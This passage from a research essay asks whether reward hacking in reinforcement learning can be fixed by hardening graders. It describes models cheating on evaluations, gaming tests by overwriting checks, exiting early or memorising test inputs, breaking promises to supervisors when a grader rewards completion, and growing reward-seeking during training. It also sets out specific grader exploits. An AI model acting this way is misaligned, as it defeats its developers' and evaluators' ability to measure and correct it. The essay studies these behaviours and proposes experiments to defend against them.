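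The exponents and starting point in the table are invented. Each task starts with $2,400 of training compute and $100 of hardening, and compute then rises a hundredfold, to $240,000 per task.

| b | c | Increase in effort | Hardening per task | Hardening relative to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 10 times | $1,000 | 0.4% |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 100 times | $10,000 | 4% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 10,000 times | $1,000,000 | 417% |

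If b/c is below 1, hardening takes a shrinking share of the budget as training grows, as the fixable account requires. If b/c is above 1, hardening eventually takes more of the budget than training does. If b is 0.3, an experiment that measured only b would give the same result whether hardening works well (c = 0.6) or barely works (c = 0.1).

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) offer a clue to what determines the ratio in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with judge models supplying the reward. Some of these judges accept meaningless answers, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". They calculated each exploit's "exposure", the expected number of rewarded uses per step at the start of training. This is the number of attempts per step, times the share that use the exploit, times the share of those that the judge accepts.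 In most runs, they had first fine-tuned the model to use the exploits more often. In all 12 of the main runs where hacking took hold, the exploit with the highest exposure took hold first. The step at which it did so was close to inversely proportional to its exposure.

If that relationship holds more widely, the time before hacking starts depends on the most exposed unrepaired exploit. Suppose the nth most exposed exploit has an exposure proportional to 1/n², and every repair costs the same. A run 100 times as long then requires 10 times as many repairs. If exposure instead falls in proportion to 1/√n, so that many exploits are nearly as exposed as the first, it requires 10,000 times as many. These two cases match the first and last rows of the table, so the cost claim may depend largely on how quickly exposure falls from the most common exploits to the rarer ones.

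Lyu and colleagues also simulated a patch in four runs by rejecting one exploit outright. Before training, they predicted which exploit would take hold instead, and they were right in three runs. Exposure was less useful for predicting later changes. In some runs, a second exploit with low starting exposure later displaced the first because the judge accepted it more reliably. Repairing the most exposed exploits would therefore delay hacking, but a long run could still end with an exploit that had low exposure before training.

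### When effort runs into a floor

The formula implies that enough effort can bring the hack rate as low as anyone likes. Adding a constant changes this:

hack rate = f + k · C^b · E^(−c).

If the floor, f, is 1% and the agreed threshold is 0.5%, no amount of hardening will meet the threshold. The two formulas can be hard to tell apart over the range of the grid, as these invented figures for one level of compute illustrate.

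| Hardening effort | Hack rate with a 1% floor | Hack rate without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 64 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 4,096 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Distinguishing 2.5% from 2.8% takes about 45,000 independent attempts per arm. Researchers may learn more by examining the hacks that remain after the most thorough hardening and asking whether any grader could catch them.

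Repairing the grader can't fix some tasks. Zhong and colleagues describe a task that requires overwriting a file several times so that nobody can recover it. From inside the container where the tests run, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. Developers can fix this by redesigning the environment so that the grader can inspect the underlying disk, or they can drop the task if they accept the loss of training data. So even if grader repairs can't reduce hacking below some level, other kinds of hardening might.

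Mahmoud and colleagues found a floor that may be harder to remove. Even when they trained with the strong judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Better judging can't fix this, because the rubrics left out much of what makes an answer good. Developers would have to write better rubrics, and that work should also count as hardening in the grid.

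### Joint outcomes

| Result across the grid | Account it favours |
|---|---|
| The hack share does not rise with compute at any level of hardening, although exploits remain | Fixable over the range tested, because the growth claim fails |
| It rises under lightly hardened graders but not under well-hardened ones | Fixable, since one large investment may be enough |
| It rises at every level, but the effort needed to hold it down grows more slowly than compute | Fixable |
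| The effort needed grows faster than compute | Structural in the long run, though hardening may stay affordable over the range tested if it starts out cheap |
| Further effort stops helping while the hack share is still above the threshold | Structural, if redesigning the environment does not help either |
| The hack share rises faster with compute under well-hardened graders than under weak ones | Structural, and formulas fitted to lightly hardened graders would underestimate the effort required |
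| The hack share falls, but the graders reject honest work or the model loses ability | Counts against the fixable account for that method of hardening |

The second and sixth results are visible only in the full grid. Testing all four levels of compute under one grader, and all four levels of hardening at one length of training, covers seven of the 16 combinations. Those seven could look the same whichever of the two results was true.

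### Supplying hardening in measured amounts

Human teams are expensive and vary in skill. Automated hacker–fixer loops, in which one AI agent attacks a grader and another repairs it, could harden graders by repeatable amounts. A researcher can keep the models and prompts constant, run the loop for a set number of rounds, and save the grader after each round.

Zeng and colleagues measured how the benefit grows with the number of rounds of hardening. Their loop used a relatively weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to harden 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. They then told a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to cheat on the tasks, and the table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

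| State of the grader | Cheating, with access to the grader's code | Cheating, without access | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3 | 69.9 | 93.1 |
| Moved to a separate sandbox | 96.1 | 30.1 | 94.4 |
| After 2 rounds | 76.8 | 18.3 | 92.8 |
| After 5 rounds | 72.9 | 13.1 | 91.8 |
| After 10 rounds | 67.0 | 12.7 | 91.5 |
| After 15 rounds | 63.1 | 12.1 | 91.2 |

If effort E is measured by the number of rounds, cheating fell between rounds 2 and 15 roughly in proportion to E^(−0.1) with access to the code and E^(−0.2) without it. These exponents are small, so with b = 0.3, offsetting a hundredfold rise in compute would require a million times the effort in the first case and a thousand times in the second.

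But the loop starts out cheap, at about $1.45 per task. A thousand times that is $1,450, about 0.6% of the $240,000 of compute in the earlier example, while a million times is $1.45 million, about six times the compute cost. Over a limited range, the starting cost can therefore matter as much as the exponent.

These calculations illustrate the method and are not forecasts. The value of b is invented, and nobody knows how closely a model's success at cheating when told to cheat tracks the hacking learned in training. Rounds are an imperfect measure of spending, because the loop can stop early on a task when its attacker finds nothing. Most of the improvement without access to the code came by round 5, which may indicate a floor for this pair of agents.

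One task shows why later rounds still found new exploits. The model had to repair a calculation in Astropy, an astronomy library. The attacker first swapped the function that compares answers for one that did nothing. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, and the attacker overwrote that too. After the fixer built the comparison into the tests, the attacker made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests and exited early. When the researchers instead collected attacks on the separated grader and made only one repair, Claude Opus 5 could still cheat on this task in all three attempts. Against the grader that had gone through the full loop, it could not cheat in any of its three attempts.

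The results of the earlier loop by Zhong and colleagues depended heavily on the tasks. On KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors, hardening cut the success rate of the publicly reported exploits from 62% to 0%. On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, it cut the success rate of another set of reported exploits only from 50% to 39%. All the KernelBench tasks they hardened use the same grading code, so a repair for one can protect the others. The final grader for the first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from the first task itself. Researchers should therefore count effort for a whole family of tasks, and expect c to be higher when the tasks share a grader.

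Automated repairs can also block honest work. On Terminal Bench, the share of legitimate attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. On KernelBench, the loop's final grader rejected every legitimate solution in the evaluation. The loop had tested its repairs only on a reference solution, which didn't load custom code in the standard way. After a model relaxed two of the defences, 92% to 98% of legitimate attempts passed and the attacks still failed. Each hardened grader in the grid therefore needs testing on varied honest solutions before anyone trains on it.

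Grader fuzzing is a simpler way to measure hardening. A program generates many deliberately wrong answers and records which ones the grader accepts. Ray also measured how many tries a search needed to find an exploit. With the faulty arithmetic grader, two tries were enough in 94 of 100 searches, and four were enough in all 100. No search succeeded with the strict version. The number of tries before the first success could measure a grader's resistance to exploits.

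Ray's zero is much weaker evidence than the zero on KernelBench, because Ray wrote the faults, the strict graders and the templates for the wrong answers. Stricter checkers can also handle fewer answer formats. Among the existing maths checkers Ray tested, the one with no false positives handled 76% of formats, compared with 90% for a more lenient one.

Two teams have built hacker–fixer loops, but neither trained a model against its hardened graders. Zeng and colleagues leave that to future work. Their saved graders could provide the hardening levels for a first grid of compute and hardening levels.

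### Adding tools as a third factor

The grid can also test Wang and Huang's Proposition 2, that evaluation falls behind unless spending on it grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. Researchers would vary the number of tools and measure how much hardening is needed to keep the hack share below the threshold.

Suppose half of all pairs of tools interact in a way that matters (α = 0.5). The table compares the effort required if it grows with the number of quality dimensions, as Wang and Huang assume, and if it grows only with the number of tools.

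| Tools | Quality dimensions | Effort, if proportional to dimensions | Effort, if proportional to tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 22 | 3.1 | 2 |
| 16 | 76 | 10.9 | 4 |

If hardening teams can keep the hack share below the threshold at 16 tools with about four times the effort they needed at four tools, spending in proportion to the number of tools is enough over this range. That would contradict the spending condition if it is read as a claim about hacking, but the theorem could still hold, because coverage might fall without more hacking. If the effort has to grow elevenfold or more, that would support Wang and Huang. It would also be some of the best evidence for the structural account, because developers keep giving agents more tools.

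Extra tools can also make a model worse for reasons unrelated to grading. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), a study of AI research agents, reports that one agent's performance dropped substantially when it gained a single irrelevant tool. To avoid this confound, every arm could list the same 16 tools while the tasks require four, eight or all 16 of them. Tasks that combine more tools tend to be harder, so the experimenter should also match them on the starting model's success rate. Thaman found more exploits in longer chains of steps, but that comparison changed the length of the job, not the number of tools.

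Testing three tool counts across the whole grid would triple the number of runs. Testing them at only one level of compute, with four levels of hardening and five seeds, takes 60 runs, 20 of which can come from the original grid.

### How many attempts and how many runs

It takes about 2,300 independent attempts per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% and a 2% hack rate at the usual 5% significance level. A single training run produces far more attempts, but they are not independent.

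Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between grading failures across eight attempts at the same problem, though problem difficulty may explain part of it. If hacks were equally correlated, running eight attempts per task would multiply the required sample by 1 + 7 × 0.53, or about 4.7. The experimenter would need about 10,900 attempts per arm, across about 1,360 tasks.

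Variation between runs is a bigger problem, because hacking often either takes over a run completely or hardly appears. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 5 of 10 seeds collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Among Lyu and colleagues' main runs that started with planted exploits, hacking took hold in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems and in none on easy ones. A million attempts from one run are therefore little help in predicting whether hacking will take hold with another seed.

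With five runs in each of two cells, an exact test reaches significance at the 5% level only if hacking takes over at least four more runs in one cell than in the other. Detecting a rise in the takeover rate from 20% to 60% would require about 23 runs per arm. The grid comes close to that number because every run contributes to both comparisons. Averaging over the other factor gives 20 runs at each level of compute and 20 at each level of hardening. Recording when hacking takes over, as well as whether it does, gives more information from the same runs.

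Five seeds per arm can be enough when runs give similar results. In an experiment where hacking never rose sharply, Zhang used five seeds per arm and estimated the difference between two arms to within 0.58 to 0.80 percentage points. But with five pairs of runs, the exact test Zhang used can't give a p-value below 0.031, however similar the runs are.

The grid would probably show whether b/c is above or below 1, but not its exact value. Suppose that hack rates in otherwise identical runs typically differ by a factor of 2.7 and that all 80 runs are independent. The grid would then estimate each exponent to within about 0.14. If the true exponents were b = 0.3 and c = 0.6, the 95% interval for the effort needed at 100 times the compute would run from about 3 to 40 times the original effort. If they were b = 0.6 and c = 0.3, it would run from about 300 times to tens of millions of times. Runs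 that share a team's grader are not fully independent, so the real intervals would be wider.

### Cost, and what small models can show

The 80 runs add up to 170,000 training steps, three quarters of them in the 20 longest runs. At the rate of Khatri and colleagues' 7,400-step run on an 8-billion-parameter model, the grid would take about 2.3 million GPU-hours and cost $4.6 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Five human teams working 640 hours each at $100 an hour would add $320,000. Saving copies of the 20 longest runs at 100, 400 and 1,600 steps, instead of training shorter runs separately, would cut the computing by a quarter, but the results at different levels of compute would no longer be independent.

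A leading lab could afford this, but most outside researchers would have to use smaller models and shorter runs. Small models can show whether hardening changes the rate at which hacking grows, and whether b/c is above or below 1 for a set of planted exploits. They can also expose problems with the method before anyone pays for a large grid.

They are less useful for studying exploits that nobody planted. Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 answers from their untrained model, and only 19 used any of the 14 kinds of exploit they studied. Control runs without planted exploits showed no hacking in 300 steps. Even if a judge had accepted every such answer, the total exposure to these exploits would have been about 70 times lower than that of any exploit that took hold first. If the number of steps before onset stays inversely proportional to exposure, hacking might have taken roughly 20,000 steps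 to appear. A small grid without planted exploits could therefore show no hacking in any cell and provide almost no information about b or c.

Planting exploits solves that problem, but the experimenter then chooses how common they are, which may largely determine the exponents. Small models will also miss exploits that take skill to find. In the KernelBench experiments, an attacker with access to the grader's code found a way to slow down the reference program, which made its own program appear almost 94,000 times faster. None of 49 attempts without that access found the trick. A grid run on a weak model would leave out such exploits and could make hardening look easier than it would be with a stronger model.

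When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated their small experiments, they found that the size of an effect may not carry over even from one to another. Researchers should therefore estimate b/c in at least two separate implementations and at two or more model sizes, using the same hardened graders, before extrapolating it. If the ratio stays below 1 as models grow, that would support the fixable account beyond the range tested. If it rises with model size, even a favourable result from small models would be a poor guide to frontier training.

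## Training under a sound grader and testing for reward-seeking

In hardening experiments, the problem counts as solved once exploits stop earning reward. That success would not rule out a second version of the structural account, which can be called the approval claim. According to this claim, even a faultless grader teaches a model to pursue the grader's approval, so that the model does the task only because the grader rewards it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model trained with a perfect grader could still misbehave where nobody is grading it or where the grader no longer has any leverage.

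Suppose two models train on the leap-year task with all 400 tests in a sealed sandbox. One learns to write the program the user asked for, and the other learns to write whatever passes the tests. Both write the full rule and earn the reward every time. Later, a user asks each for the same program in a project whose test file wrongly lists 1900 as a leap year. The first model writes the correct rule and points out the bad test, while the second writes a program that passes the test.

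Experimenters cannot detect this difference from hack rates in training, because under a fully sound grader the hack rate is zero whatever the model has learned. More training with the same grader won't correct the second model either, because it never loses any reward. Experimenters have to measure reward-seeking directly. Reward-seeking is the model's tendency to act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, whether or not it exploits a fault. A model can also hack without reward-seeking, for example if it has picked up a habit of skipping difficult tests and never considers the grader.

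### How correct answers can reinforce the wrong reasons

Outcome-based training tends to strengthen whatever reasoning leads to a rewarded answer. Training with a sound grader therefore favours reasoning about the grader only if that reasoning produces more correct answers. This might happen when instructions are vague and guessing about the tests helps the model decide what to write.

In a made-up case, a model earns reward on 60% of attempts under either a sound or a faulty grader when it thinks about what the user wants. When it thinks about what the tests check, it earns reward on 65% of attempts under the sound grader and 85% under the faulty one, where it finds some exploits. Thinking about the tests therefore adds 5 percentage points under the sound grader and 25 under the faulty one. There is still pressure towards reward-seeking under the sound grader, but it is a fifth as strong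 as under the faulty one.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, showed that training only on honest outcomes can increase hacking. They prompted GPT-4o-mini in a way that encouraged hacking, kept only the solutions without hacks, and trained the model on them with the prompt removed. The model hacked more afterwards. About half of the reasoning in the training data mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests.

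This is only indirect evidence for the approval claim. The experiment used supervised training on 146 examples, not RL, and the suspicious reasoning came from a prompt that ordinary training would not include. Hacking fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had high rates of hacking before the training, but it fell less than when they were trained on data generated without that prompt. Training on the final answers without the reasoning would help show whether the reasoning was responsible, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this test would be valuable.

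### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to measure reward-seeking. The method changes what a model believes about its grader and checks whether its behaviour follows. It has four steps:

1. Choose two options with no right answer, such as building a Python list with a one-line "comprehension" or with an explicit loop.
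2. Generate thousands of articles, memos and other documents set in a world where the grader prefers comprehensions and another party, such as users, prefers loops.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning the preferences, and count how often each one uses comprehensions.

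The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = R(grader prefers f, other party prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, other party prefers f).

Here f is one of the options, and R is how often the copy with those beliefs chooses it. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means it sides with the other party. A gap of zero could mean it ignores both or weighs them equally. When averaging over several options, the researchers use the difference in log-odds instead, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much closer to that limit.

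The second party addresses a problem from early trials. If a model learns only that the grader likes comprehensions, it may infer that users like them too, and use them for that reason. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, and started using comprehensions. Putting the two parties in conflict rules out this explanation.

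Højmark and colleagues added other controls:

- Each party gets the same number of documents and almost exactly the same amount of text, about 10 million tokens.
- The documents describe what each party prefers but never how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.
- Some pairs of copies learn about a conflict that doesn't involve the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership. These pairs show whether a model has become more responsive to authorities in general.

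Stating the preferences in a prompt would take much less work, but models often recognize such a prompt as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 noticed the contrast between the user and the grader, treated it as a test, and sided with the user.

To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader. Still, changes in the gap are probably more trustworthy than its absolute size.

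They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with RL on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that hacked. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. This matched Redwood's impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

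The documents never mentioned the exploits that these models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest a general sensitivity to the grader. But the comparison doesn't show that the faulty grader caused it, because the models that hacked had also received more RL than the originals, and no third version had the same amount of RL with protected test files.

### Reward-seeking during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run used RL to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding-style choices, six pairs of parties and both directions of preference. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

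On average, the grader gap rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between other parties changed much less, although the gap between users and EU law probably rose a little too. The rise in the grader gap was clearest on short Python tasks and less consistent elsewhere. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably fell.

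The researchers estimate a probability of more than 99.9% that the average grader gap rose. That estimate accounts for the limited number of sampled attempts, but not for variation between fine-tunes or between RL runs. They fine-tuned each copy only once. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates varied by 4 percentage points, though the repeats shared most of their documents. They studied only one RL run, so they couldn't measure how much the trend varies between runs.

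They also tested a higher-stakes choice, in which the model can't finish a coding job without a particular tool but has to promise a supervisor never to use it. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise: grader rewards completion | Breaks promise: grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
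|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards completion rather than honesty multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before learning about either party's preferences. Believing that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, while believing that it rewards honesty removed most of the dishonesty. The late checkpoint may already have assumed that finishing the task earned reward. A second test, in which the model could finish its task only by falsifying figures in a report, showed the same pattern.

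Some of the trend might come from changes other than reward-seeking. Later checkpoints mentioned the implanted preferences more often in their reasoning, even in reasoning of similar length. To check whether this explained the trend, Højmark and colleagues kept only the attempts in which the model recalled the preferences correctly, and the average grader gap still rose. But this filter kept at most about 1% of the early checkpoint's attempts on each of the ten task sets added to the original four. They also haven't compared the grader with a party as closely tied to programming, such as the people who wrote Python's official style guide. If later checkpoints think more about programming, they might recall the grader's preferences more easily than those of users or executives.

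Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes. They cite another Anthropic result that Claude Fable 5 increasingly tracked during training whether its environment was exploitable, and that this tracking could affect its behaviour. A model can represent information about its grader without aiming to satisfy it, so these results are weaker evidence of reward-seeking than the grader gap.

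The o3 results are the best evidence so far that reward-seeking can grow during a large RL run, but they don't show whether reward hacking is structural or fixable. The researchers did not vary how sound the graders were, so the growth could have come from faults that rewarded thinking about the grader, or it could have happened under any grader. The model also had no safety training, which limits what the results show about released models. Safety training might teach a model to put its developers' wishes first, or it might only teach the model that graders reward looking aligned.

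### A three-arm experiment

The missing experiment would start from one model and measure the grader gap in three arms:

- No RL: the starting model as it is.
- Sound grader: RL with an exact grader in a sealed environment.
- Faulty grader: the same RL, on the same tasks and with the same compute, but with several planted exploits that earn reward.

Short programs with few possible inputs would suit this experiment because the sound grader could test every input. Experimenters should measure the gap on similar programming tasks, since a model may be reward-seeking in one kind of work and not in another. They also need to check that the models in all three arms recall the implanted beliefs equally well, because a model that forgot them would appear not to be reward-seeking.

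| Gap after sound-grader RL | Gap after faulty-grader RL | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Same as without RL | Higher | Reward-seeking comes from faults in the grader, which favours the fixable account |
| Higher than without RL | About the same as with the sound grader | RL teaches reward-seeking whatever the grader's faults, which supports the approval claim |
| Higher than without RL | Higher still | Hardening reduces reward-seeking but does not prevent it |
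| Same as without RL | Same as without RL | Counts against the approval claim at this scale, unless the run was too short or the model too weak |

The first result would need a follow-up. If a sound grader pushes the model towards reward-seeking only a fifth as strongly, as in the made-up case above, a run of equal length might end before the gap becomes noticeable. Experimenters should extend the sound-grader arm and measure the gap at several checkpoints. A slow but steady rise in the gap would still support the approval claim.

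If the second result occurred, hardening might still stop exploits in training, but it would leave a different problem that developers would have to address in some other way. To find out how much that problem matters, experimenters could give the trained models new tasks, some with wrong tests and some with no tests. If the models from the sound-grader arm did honest work on both kinds, their larger grader gap would be less worrying.

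Many research groups could afford these measurements. Five seeds in each RL arm plus the starting model would give 11 models to test. Testing each with three coding-style choices, two directions of preference and two pairs of parties (grader against users, and users against leadership) would take 132 fine-tunes, on about 2.7 billion tokens in total. An effect as large as the 53-point rise in gpt-oss-120b would be easy to see, but a rise like Kimi K2.5's 13 points would be harder to distinguish from variation between fine-tunes.

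A smaller version, which would be a quick first test, could measure the grader gap in the models that Wong and colleagues have already trained with and without a loophole. The models would need to be capable enough to reason about their graders.

### Switching a hacking model to the true reward

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, ran an experiment similar to the sound-grader arm, but started from a model that had already learned to hack. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with a test suite that had three known exploits. At regular intervals, they showed the model a fixed set of wrong programs that this suite accepted, and asked whether each program was correct, whether a limited grader would accept it, and how to pass without doing the task. The "internalization score" is the share of programs for which the model gave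 clear, specific answers to all three questions.

The score rose before hacking became common. It passed 35% at about step 124, and hacking reached a sustained rate of 25% at about step 164. Models with similarly low hack rates can also differ greatly in what they have learned. Among checkpoints where less than 5% of attempts were hacks, the hack rate 20 steps later was about 5% for those with low scores and 37% for those with high scores.

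At about step 180, the researchers made several copies of the model and continued training each with a different reward.

| Reward after step 180 | Internalization score | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 74% | 40% |
| True reward, from the complete test suite | 71% | 3% |
| Random reward | About 15% | 4–7% |

Training on the true reward for 80 steps almost eliminated hacking but barely changed the score. When the researchers switched the model back to the faulty grader, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

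This shows that a sound grader can suppress hacking without removing what the model has learned about exploits, but it is weaker evidence that the model still wanted the grader's approval. The three questions measure whether the model understands how a wrong program could fool a grader, which an honest code reviewer also needs to know. Hacking could also have returned quickly without a lasting motive. About 3% of attempts were still hacks when the faulty grader came back, which is probably much higher than the rate at the start of training.

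If reward hacking is fixable, the result suggests that developers should seal exploits before the model learns them. To test this, experimenters could train one model with the true reward from the start and another with the faulty grader followed by the true reward. They should match how often the two models use the exploit, then train both with the same faulty grader. If the second model still returned to hacking much faster than the first took it up, its earlier training with the faulty grader would have had a lasting effect.

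Beigi and colleagues also found that score and hack rate both rose with model size. With the same training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with a score of 10% and a hack rate of 8%, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 62% and 48%, and a 14-billion-parameter model reached 78% and 65%. They call this a threshold, although three sizes are too few to tell a threshold from a steady rise. A threshold does fit Zhang's finding that models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters showed no growth in false positives. A three-arm experiment on models that small could easily find no reward-seeking in any arm, and we would learn little from it about larger models.

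### How learned hacking affects other behaviour

Reward hacking can also change how a model behaves outside the tasks where it learned to hack. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on coding environments with exploitable graders. The models then reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to be aligned and undermined safety work. Inoculation prompting, in which the system prompt used during training describes hacking as acceptable, largely prevented these other behaviors, even though the models still learned to hack.

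In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it for 24 steps on programming problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by stopping the program before the tests ran or by storing the expected answers. Models that learned to hack showed more misalignment on a range of tests. Inoculated models hacked too, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in a separate replication, so its effect may depend on the model or the environment.

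The experiment included a patched version of the environment, in which training did not increase misalignment. In the original environment, some models did not learn the exploits, and their misalignment did not rise either. Both comparisons suggest that learning to hack, rather than RL itself, caused the misalignment. This favours the view that reward hacking is fixable, because removing the exploits would also prevent the resulting misalignment.

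However, the patched version was not a clean test of a sound grader. If it kept the incorrect tests, correct programs would have failed and the model would have earned little reward for honest work. A grader that rarely gives reward does little to train a model to seek its approval. The three-arm experiment avoids this problem because correct programs earn reward in both RL arms.

A useful fourth arm would test inoculation by using the same faulty grader with a prompt that permits hacking. If the grader gap grew under the faulty grader only when the prompt was absent, that would suggest models become reward-seeking when they learn to choose reward over their developers' wishes. A sound grader creates fewer such conflicts, so this result would count against the approval claim. If the gap grew equally with and without the prompt, earning reward might be enough by itself to make models reward-seeking.

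Jose and Stastny also give a reason for caution about implanted beliefs. They tried to inoculate a model by fine-tuning it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then endorsed that view, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Documents that linked hacking to a new trait, a preference for judging actions by their consequences, did have the intended effect. The researchers suspect that this kind of fine-tuning creates new associations more easily than it overrides old ones.

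The coding-style measurements are probably less vulnerable to this problem, because few models have firm beliefs about which quotation marks a grader prefers. They also measure what a model does right after learning the belief, not how the belief shapes later training. The promise-breaking test is more vulnerable because one of its two model copies has to believe that OpenAI's leadership values finishing the task above honesty, which may contradict what the model already knows. Experimenters should therefore use both kinds of test in all three arms, and be cautious about any difference that appears only in the promise-breaking test.

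## Why results from current labs do not settle the question

It is hard to tell from released models whether reward hacking grows as RL runs get longer, even though the leading AI companies do the longest runs. Several outside organisations now test these companies' models for cheating, and some of the newest models do very well. But a released model reflects everything its developer changed since the previous one, and the tests don't reveal how much RL the model received or how sound the graders used in its training were.

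### The latest figures

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave on safety tests. It includes the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

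| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The 25 scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. With so few scenarios, a single one can account for most of a low score. A model that cheated in one run out of five in one scenario, and never in the other 24, would average 0.8%. If it always cheated in that one scenario, it would average about 4%. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

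*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes cybersecurity tests in which a model has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. The model may attack the target only within a stated scope. A monitor model read the reasoning and actions in each attempt and flagged anything outside the scope or against the rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked the machine they were running on, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. It found no clear relationship between these rates and model capability.

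Cheating made it hard for the evaluation group METR to measure capability. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, there were more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. In one attempt, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

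| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. After it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the long tasks, which implies that it detected cheating in every attempt it collected on them.

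*SpecBench*, the benchmark that compares visible tests of single features with hidden tests that combine them, found smaller gaps between the two pass rates in stronger models, as ranked by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, and stronger models passed more of the hidden ones, but even the strongest had a gap. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks with a reference solution of under 10,000 lines of code, but 100 points on tasks of more than 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. In the most blatant case, an agent asked to build a compiler instead wrote a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs.

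### What each account can take from them

Supporters of the fixable account can point to successive models from one developer. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. If Opus 5.5 received more RL, as seems likely, hacking fell while RL compute rose. The differences in cheating rates between developers also suggest that their choices matter a great deal. AISI similarly concludes from its own results that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially affect how much models cheat. SpecBench found smaller gaps in stronger models, which also fits this account.

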